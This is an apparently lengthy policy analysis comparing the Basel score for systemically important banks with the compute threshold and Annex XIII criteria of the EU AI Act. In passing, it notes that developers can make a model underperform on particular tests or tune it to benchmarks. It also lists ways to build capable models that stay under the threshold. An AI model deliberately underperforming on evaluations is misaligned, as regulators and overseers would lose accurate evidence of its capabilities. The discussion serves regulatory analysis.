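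The Office of Financial Research also ranked American banks by several outside measures, so we can check whether the ranking by assets or by the full score comes closer to them. Two of these measures have not yet appeared in this report. The distress insurance premium is a bank's share of the cost of a hypothetical policy protecting the whole financial system. The contagion index, which uses only balance sheet data, multiplies a bank's net worth by its leverage and by the share of its liabilities that other financial firms hold. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the office's published rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

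| Yardstick | Banks compared | Correlation with total assets | Correlation with the Basel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 26 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Distress insurance premium | 26 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contagion index | 25 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Bailout funds received, 2007–09 | 24 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The full score does not track any of the four measures of systemic risk better than assets alone. With so few banks, the differences are uncertain, and the measures themselves are biased toward size. Size is the most important ingredient of ΔCoVaR, a key one in the insurance premium and an explicit part of the contagion index. Bailout money depends on which banks got into trouble as well as on which were systemically important, and a larger bank needs a larger rescue.

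The custody banks account for much of the gap on bailouts. Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Northern Trust rank seventh, eighth and ninth by score, but sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first by bailout money. They needed comparatively little in a crisis that began with mortgages. A crisis that began in the settlement of securities would have affected them more. No measure based on size would have identified the Bank of New York as a risk in 1985, when a computer failure left it unable to pass on securities it had received for others and the Federal Reserve had to lend it $23 billion.

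Custody assets are only a rough proxy for this danger. In 2016, JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave Bank of New York Mellon as the only provider. The Office of Financial Research noted that this would not change Bank of New York Mellon's score, and argued that the score should change.

On this evidence, the extra indicators hardly help to rank the largest banks, but they are useful for identifying smaller banks that others cannot easily replace. A high correlation between the score and size can't show whether it is right to add those few banks. Likewise, if a second indicator agrees with training compute for nearly all AI models, its value depends on the exceptions, such as a specialised biology model trained with modest compute.

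### Yardsticks that disagree

One objection to all such tests is that the market measures disagree with one another. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, applied several of them to American financial institutions and found that different measures identified different institutions as systemically important. The rankings largely matched those produced by sorting firms by market risk or by liabilities. If so, the measures add little to those two simple numbers, and a bank score that disagrees with them may still track systemic risk.

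The American rankings support this, except at the very top. American Express ranked ninth on the contagion index and last of 27 on ΔCoVaR. Wells Fargo, with assets of $1.9 trillion, had an SRISK of zero in September 2016, apparently because its share price was relatively steady. State Street ranked sixth on SRISK and thirteenth on ΔCoVaR.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledged that share prices reflect general market sentiment and may not fully include the losses a bank's failure would impose on outsiders, which are the reason for designation. Shareholders have little reason to care about those losses, since they lose their own money whether or not outsiders do. Measures based on share prices are also unlikely to pick up substitutability, and subsidiaries of foreign banks have no share price of their own.

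Defenders of the measures can point to the *Systemic Risk Measurement Stocktake*, which applied them to listed American financial institutions from 1927 to 2023. For each episode of financial stress, the researchers estimated the measures in the quarter before it began and compared them with what followed, including share returns, lending and bank failures. The measures predicted which banks would suffer and how stress would reach the wider economy. Far less data is available for the Basel score, whose inputs became public only in 2014.

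This is a good answer to the objection that the measures are noise, but a weaker one to the objection that they measure the wrong thing. A measure that predicts which banks will do badly in a crisis identifies vulnerable banks, while the Basel score is meant to identify banks whose failure would hurt others. The same six American banks rank highest on the Basel score, ΔCoVaR and the distress insurance premium. But they are also the six largest, so this agreement doesn't show whether the full score adds anything to size alone.

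### How far a score could be wrong

Passmore and von Hafften (2017), in *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, used market valuations to estimate how imprecise the score is for any single bank, assuming that it is right on average. The cut-off would have to fall from 130 points to 52 to give 95% confidence that no G-SIB was missed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that gap implies a standard error of about 47 points, nearly half the width of a bucket.

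The median score among the 106 banks at the end of 2014 was 50, so a cut-off at 52 would have designated almost half of them instead of 30 banks. The calculation accounts only for false negatives, not for the cost of regulating dozens of banks that probably pose no global danger.

Passmore and von Hafften also argued that the surcharges were too low. From the worst returns of large banks between 2008 and 2013, they estimated how much capital would have kept G-SIBs alive without a bailout:

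| Bucket | Basel surcharge | Best estimate, little short-term funding | Best estimate, heavy short-term funding | Optimistic estimate, little short-term funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | 7.75% | 13.25% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% | 3.25% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6.25% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.75% | 8.25% | 1.0% |

The optimistic column keeps the cut-off at 130 and uses the lower end of the estimated probabilities of failure. Its surcharge equals Basel's for a bank in bucket 1 with little short-term funding, so the case for a higher surcharge is less certain for such a bank than for the largest banks. In the published version (2019), the baseline increase is between 3 and 8.25 percentage points. *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021) proposes further changes to the calibration, starting with how supervisors estimate the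 probability of failure.

Most of this disagreement is about how strict the duties should be once a bank is on the list. A regulator can rank banks well and still require too little capital. The finding about short-term funding raises a more basic problem with the scores themselves, because two banks with the same score could need surcharges several percentage points apart.

### What changed after designation

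The Basel Committee's 2022 evaluation examined whether systemic risk fell after the Committee's reforms. It compared market measures for 68 listed banks (54 for SRISK) before and after each country announced the new rules, using data up to 2019. ΔCoVaR and MES were roughly 45% to 55% lower after the announcement of the risk-based capital rules. The difference disappeared when the evaluation controlled for other factors that affected all banks in the same period. Most countries acted at about the same time, so the data can't separate the reforms' effect from a general recovery.

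The comparison between G-SIBs and other banks is more relevant to the score. An extra percentage point of common equity, relative to risk-weighted assets, was associated with a fall in ΔCoVaR of about 0.11 for G-SIBs and 0.04 for other banks. The difference was even larger for MES but not significant for SRISK. Extra capital therefore seems to reduce systemic risk more when G-SIBs hold it, as one would expect if the Committee had designated the right group. But a list drawn up by size would have contained most of the same banks and would probably have passed this test too.

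The Committee also compared the behaviour of 105 banks between 2005 and 2018. After designation, G-SIBs slowed the growth of their assets and reduced their trading securities and their share of hard-to-value assets relative to other banks. The Committee called these results indicative, because supervisors do not choose G-SIBs at random, but they suggest that banks respond to what the score measures. If banks respond by giving up dangerous business, the danger falls along with the score. But they can also lower the score without reducing the danger, by moving that business off the balance sheet only on the reporting date.

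### Two cases from March 2023

Credit Suisse had been on the list of G-SIBs for years, with a score of 270 in the 2015 exercise. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On 15 March, Switzerland's financial regulator and central bank stated that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for systemically important banks. Four days later, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over, with emergency loans from the central bank and a state guarantee against some of the losses.

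The designation was correct, in that the authorities plainly feared what the bank's collapse would do. But the protection that designation was supposed to bring fell short, and a better score would not have changed that. The extra capital did not stop customers from losing confidence, and the authorities chose a supported takeover instead of using the plans for winding up a failed G-SIB.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which lent to technology companies and held their cash, is a harder case for the score. It was the sixteenth-largest American bank, with about $209 billion in assets and $175 billion in deposits, when California's regulator closed it on 10 March, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). New York's regulator closed the smaller Signature Bank two days later. Neither bank was on the global list, as Quartz reported, yet the US authorities invoked a "systemic risk exception"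 for both. This let them protect all deposits, including those far above the insured limit.

Using the full score instead of size alone would hardly have helped. In the 2015 data, BB&T and SunTrust, two ordinary banks similar in size to SVB, each scored 14, and the broker Charles Schwab, with $209 billion in assets, scored 25. SVB would have needed several times as many points as BB&T or SunTrust to reach even the cut-off of 52 that Passmore and von Hafften proposed. The indicators were available for banks of this kind, and the Global Association of Risk Professionals (2023) used them to calculate the American version of the score for SVB and other mid-sized banks after the collapse. But none of Basel's thirteen indicators measures uninsured deposits, which customers can withdraw within hours.

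By the Basel Committee's own standard, SVB was probably not a false negative, because the Basel score is meant to identify banks that could damage the world financial system. The American exception has a lower threshold, requiring only a risk at the national level. The authorities also acted on fear of what might follow, and nobody knows how much damage closing SVB without the exception would have done.

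More seriously, SVB was dangerous partly because other banks resembled it. Rising interest rates had cut the value of the bonds that many American banks held, and several of those banks also depended on large uninsured deposits. When one such bank failed, depositors had reason to withdraw their money from the others. The Basel score assesses each bank separately, so a bank's score does not rise because other banks share its weakness. MES and ΔCoVaR can in principle detect this shared risk, because they measure how share prices fall together. The equivalent for AI would be a flaw common to many mid-sized models, each too small to designate on its own.

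## Training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability

Ranking banks by total exposures alone gives largely the same order as using all thirteen indicators, and the other twelve matter mainly for a few custodian banks. The AI Act's compute threshold also relies on scale, but it works only if training compute closely tracks what a model can do. That link has weakened considerably since the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP.

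### Estimating compute from parameters and data

Researchers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of compute, such as the operations that relate distant parts of a long text to each other.

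"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a third of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above that level. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) complained that the rules did not specify how to treat mixtures of experts, and recommended counting the training of every expert. The lower figure already does so, because different tokens activate different experts, and counting 37 billion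 parameters for every token includes all the operations the chips performed.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months before DeepSeek-V3. That is over the threshold and more than eleven times the compute used for V3. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months.

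### Four premises

The fullest defence of training compute is still the 2024 paper by Heim and Koessler. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Training compute predicts capability.
2. Capability predicts harm potential.
3. Developers know the figure early, and outsiders can check it.
4. The other available measures do worse at the same job.

The first premise comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. As compute grows, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. The second premise is that people can misuse a more capable model for more dangerous purposes, and that more people will come to rely on it. This premise requires separate evidence from tests of what models help people do.

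Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but they concede that each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8³, or about 0.5.

On the third premise, they add that compute is hard to game. A developer can make a model do badly on a particular test without weakening it much, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks spending. They estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, so a threshold at that level exempts most startups and universities.

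The fourth premise is a modest claim, because Heim and Koessler agree that capability tests are a better proxy for risk than compute. But the tests are harder to carry out and come later, so developers can't use them to decide how to protect a model during training. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that compute should only be an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. They think a cruder proxy should trigger less costly and more provisional duties.

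### Compute and capability when the recipe stays the same

The first premise holds up well for models that share the same algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score per model. They then related the score to training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

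Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. At that rate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

But b has been rising by about 0.30 a year among the most capable models. A developer who waits 16 months can therefore gain as much from a better recipe as from ten times the compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, every year.

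The estimates behind this average vary widely. The estimated annual factor is 5 with the value of k from the first Llama generation and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Each generation contributed only four models, and with statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

### Gains in algorithmic efficiency

Training becomes more efficient when developers find ways for a model to learn more from each operation. The biggest improvement was probably the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM.

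Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress have risen. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's study of 231 models, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a 2024 study's range, in which the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his best guess was a factor of 10 a year (80% interval 2 to 50) once post-training, meaning everything after the main training run, is included. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability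 with the least training compute.

The last column of the table shows what each central estimate implies for the threshold.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years for what first took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study, pre-training only | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, February 2026, all training | 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ |
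| MIRI | 60 times | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 10²³ FLOP two years later, which is the Commission's rough criterion for counting a model as general-purpose at all.

These numbers are too uncertain to rely heavily on any one of them. Few developers publish their training compute, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. Epoch AI's newsletter also reports a criticism of one of Ho's own papers, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, progress might be as much as nine times slower than he estimated. Still, even at the low end of his interval, the compute needed would halve every year.

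Small developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. In an experiment that the newsletter describes, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the trend gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If much of the measured progress comes from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a developer with a small budget can't get all of it. That would strengthen the case for a compute threshold, but the largest experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of 10²³ FLOP.

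### Better data and distillation

Good data saves compute because duplicates and junk use up operations without teaching the model much. Developers now filter web text heavily and add material aimed at the tasks they care about, some of it written by other models. Ho suspects that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data, though nobody has measured the share. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute. On a widely used test of general knowledge, gpt-oss-20b (2025) does far better than GPT-3 (2020). Results on that test suggest a yearly gain of 2 to 5 times from data and algorithms together.

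Hooker reports that the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs much worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But parameter counts can overstate the difference in compute, because small models often train on much more data. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. That is still a large difference, and it counts against the first premise because the better model used less compute.

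Distillation saves even more compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", which are easier to learn from than raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a released model's capabilities from the training run that originally produced them.

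Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, but this reflects little of the teacher model's contribution. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the model doesn't adjust its parameters. If Llama 3.1 405B generated a trillion tokens to train a student model, the student's total would grow by about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of what Meta used to train the teacher. Someone must first train a capable teacher, so distillation mostly spreads dangerous capabilities that already exist. But it can spread them to a model below the threshold, whose developer has no duty to test for them.

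### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Since late 2024, developers have used far more reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did before. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of steps before they answer.

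Reasoning training had a large effect on capability. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* estimates that the improvement on some benchmarks was about as large as that from the Transformer.

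Training compute can reflect very little of this while reinforcement learning remains small relative to pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 1% as much for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold would raise the total by only 9%, and increasing it a hundredfold would nearly double the total, to 10²⁵ FLOP.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute ranking models in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI used less training compute for it than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09.

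Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They pointed out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case, and that regulators could not sensibly re-measure every adapted version of a model. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought regulators should allow for that when setting the threshold. Their recommendation was reasonable in 2024, but Recital 111, which counts all training before release, has held up better.

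Training compute may later err in the other direction and overstate gains in capability. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used OpenAI's published results to estimate that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer. If so, the early gains took little compute because reinforcement learning started from a low level, and further training will add many FLOP for modest improvement. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

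### Computation when the model answers

A user can also buy capability after training ends. With more inference, a model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research in which ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (powers of ten):

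effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude). A model with DeepSeek-V3's training compute would need only about five times the usual inference compute to match one trained at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

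Ord notes that the rule has limits. Many techniques eventually stop benefiting from more inference, although OpenAI showed that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most where an answer is easy to verify. This probably makes it more useful to a hacker, who can run an attack and see whether it works, than to someone designing a pathogen, who would need a laboratory to find out.

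More inference makes a model more capable, but its cost limits how many people can use the model that way. If every task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips that trained a model can initially run only 1% as many copies of it. But an attacker may need the highest setting for only a handful of tasks, and prices are falling fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after excluding the effect of cheaper chips and comparing only open models.

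*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance. Ord sees a serious difficulty with adding it to the threshold, which would then classify ways of using a model rather than the model itself. A provider cannot know in advance how much computation each customer will use. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This rule would cover DeepSeek's R1, though regulators would have to decide how much a model must benefit to qualify.

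In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord states that pre-training stalled at around the scale of GPT-4, as reports at the time suggested. But total training compute has kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 24 times as much as GPT-4. Pre-training could still have stalled if much of the increase went into reinforcement learning. Either way, the leading developers evidently still think larger training runs are worth paying for.

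### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Before the first reasoning models came out, Hooker had already published a critique listing most of the ways a model can improve without more training compute. She concluded that compute thresholds "are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Justifying a threshold would require predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record at that. They can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but not whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

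She also objects, less convincingly, that a threshold counts two models with the same training compute as equally risky, even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. That would be a defect in a measure of risk, but designation targets harm potential, so treating the two models alike is arguably right.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker identified real challenges but misjudged the purpose of thresholds. In their view, compute only has to separate a few models that deserve a closer look from the thousands that don't, without ranking them by danger. Later tests can then clear the harmless ones. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would leave regulators time to adjust. *Beyond Training* (2026) also calls compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but insists that they don't govern what happens after training.

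The defence works for false positives but is much less convincing for false negatives, because a model that never crosses the threshold never reaches the later tests. Better algorithms, better data, distillation, early reinforcement learning and extra inference all make false negatives more likely, because they give models more capability for less training compute. *Beyond Training* also lists ways to deliberately build a frontier model below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones and expanding a trained model. A first filter should flag too many models rather than too few, and a fixed compute threshold gets worse at this every year. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP.

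Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, and replacing compute alone with an index of several measures. Like a Basel score, a percentile depends on a model's position among its peers. It keeps the number of designated models manageable, but it would exempt most of a year's models even if most of them were dangerous.

### Specialised models

Biological design tools are a different kind of false negative. They are trained on protein or DNA sequences and propose new ones. Researchers use these designs to develop drugs and enzymes, but someone might use them to make a toxin or a virus more harmful. Because such a tool is trained on one narrow kind of data, it can become very good with far less compute than a general chatbot. Epoch AI searched for biology models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none.

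President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked in January 2025, set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general limit. According to Hooker, xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, was already six times over that figure, and several others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were decidedly more dangerous than earlier ones, which suggests that the lower threshold mostly produced false positives. Developers could also easily avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, in which case only the general limit applied. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model, can work with such sequences although they never made up most of its training data.

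Heim and Koessler argue that specialised models should largely be left to other laws, such as rules on biology itself. This is a reasonable answer to critics who expect one threshold to catch everything, but it doesn't help with ESM3 if that protein model is both general enough to fall under the AI Act and as dangerous as some argue. The EU would have to cut its threshold to a tenth of the present level to include ESM3, and further still to include a model like xTrimoPGLM. Most of the additional models covered would be ordinary chatbots. A test of biological knowledge would probably identify the dangerous models while including far fewer harmless ones.

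### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more for which it cannot rule this out. The list stops at around mid-2025, so the number is surely higher now. The list counts training runs, not products, so further versions built on the same run do not add to the total.

Much of the list is informed guesswork. Only nine of the 33 entries are labelled "high-precision". Eight, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure, and Epoch AI includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For many others, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵,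 well over it. Entries estimated this way can't be evidence that compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI derived the compute from the capability. They also confirm that outsiders can seldom check the figure in practice, contrary to the third premise.

Two forecasts from 2025 predict that the number of AI models above compute thresholds will rise quickly: *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* The Epoch AI forecast counts only notable models, such as those that set records or gather many citations.

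| Threshold | Date | Central forecast | Range | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | Not given here | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 | Epoch AI |

Cheaper hardware contributes to the rise. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the 10²⁵ FLOP training run that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million would cost a little over $3 million two years later. The threshold increasingly applies to the smaller developers it was meant to exclude.

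Heim and Koessler noted that regulators have reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because the same danger needs less compute. The growing number of models is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless or that society has learned to cope with them. Raising it to a tenth of the largest known training run would now put it at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exclude both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Lowering it tenfold a year for two years, in line with Ho's best guess, would put it at 10²³ FLOP, a level that at least 324 models had probably passed by May 2025.

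## The designation criteria in the EU AI Act

The AI Act can also cover dangerous models below the compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII when making such a decision. These criteria are the closest EU counterpart to Basel's thirteen indicators.

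### Presumption and decision

For judging high-impact capabilities, Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, refers to suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, as well as compute. Read literally, this means that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would qualify if tests showed that it matched the most advanced models. This hardly matters in practice, because the European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that it does not expect providers of models below 10²⁵ FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless the Commission itself has designated the model.

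A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. Article 52, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*, allows this only "exceptionally" and puts the burden of proof on the provider. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider generally can't base the argument on its safeguards, because the Commission takes the view that safeguards reduce the risk a model presents without changing its classification, which is consistent with a rule aimed at potential harm.

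The Commission has to justify designating a model that falls below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise its AI Office. It can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*. Once the Commission has designated a model by decision, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new and detailed reasons. One such reason could be that the most advanced models have improved enough that the designated model no longer counts as having high-impact capabilities.

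A designation may cover several products, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model. On this view, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1 adds to the compute of V3. When a different company modifies the model, it normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level.

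### The seven criteria

The table follows the order of the official text, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces.

| Criterion | What a regulator would have to measure | When the figure exists |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The values that make up the model | Before training |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Tokens, plus some measure of quality | Before training |
| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or estimates of cost, time and energy | Before training, as an estimate |
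| (d) Input and output modalities | The kinds of data the model handles, and the state of the art for each | Mostly before training |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | Range of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | After training |
| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach | Registered business users in the EU, with a presumption at 10,000 | After release |
| (g) Registered end-users | Registered users, with no threshold | After release |

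Anyone can count the *parameters* of a model with published weights, but Annex XIII does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only the active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the two counts differ by a factor of 18.

*Data* is harder to measure, because tokens capture only its size. Developers can also get different token counts for the same text, since models split words into tokens differently. A developer may train on the same text several times, so a regulator would have to choose between counting the tokens in the data set and counting the tokens the model processed. Annex XIII gives no unit for quality. A regulator could train identical small models on samples from two data sets and see which does better, but this would require a research project and access to data that developers guard closely.

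*Compute* is the one criterion with an established unit. Annex XIII also allows it to be indicated by a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training. All of these depend on the hardware. A training run that takes 53,000 A100 chips a week would take 1,000 of them about a year, so duration doesn't indicate compute unless the number of chips is also known. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 draws up to 400 watts and its successor, the H100, up to 700, but the H100 performs about three times as many operations per second. At full speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore use about 3.6 gigawatt-hours on A100s and 2.0 on H100s.

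Energy consumption may not provide an independent check on training compute. Providers that do not know their energy consumption may estimate it from the computation they used, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office does the same where their figures are missing. A regulator who inferred compute from such an estimate would be reasoning in a circle.

The Commission's rules for counting training compute do little to capture distillation. A provider must count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly accessible, but need not count the compute used to train the teacher model that produced the data.

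*Modalities* are the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. Because they are categories, a regulator can record them but can't rank models by them. Annex XIII refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality but doesn't provide any, and the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption is the same for all modalities. The Commission would have to decide separately what counts as an advanced image, speech or protein model. Still, the mention of biological sequences gives it a basis for considering whether to designate a model like ESM3, which is well below the compute threshold, provided that ESM3 is general-purpose.

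*Benchmarks and evaluations* are the broadest criterion and the one that comes closest to measuring capability directly. They include the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, which depends on how one divides up tasks. Translation between the EU's 24 official languages could count as one task or, with each direction counted separately, 552. A regulator assessing adaptability would have to measure how much extra training a model needs to learn something new. Autonomy could mean the length of the jobs a model finishes without help. Annex XIII does not define "scalability", which could refer either to how much a model gains from extra inference or to how many copies can run at once.

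Tool use is an awkward criterion because it depends on the product as much as on the model. One company may give a model a web browser and the ability to run programs, while another uses the same model only to answer questions. Yet the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating it. Methods for testing autonomy and tool use are still being developed. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models.

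The *business users* criterion has the only numerical threshold in Annex XIII. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. Because the criterion concerns availability, a business that registers but never uses the model appears to count. The *end-users* criterion has no threshold, and the text does not limit the count to people in the EU. Both counts depend on registration, which a freely downloadable model does not require.

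### A checklist without weights

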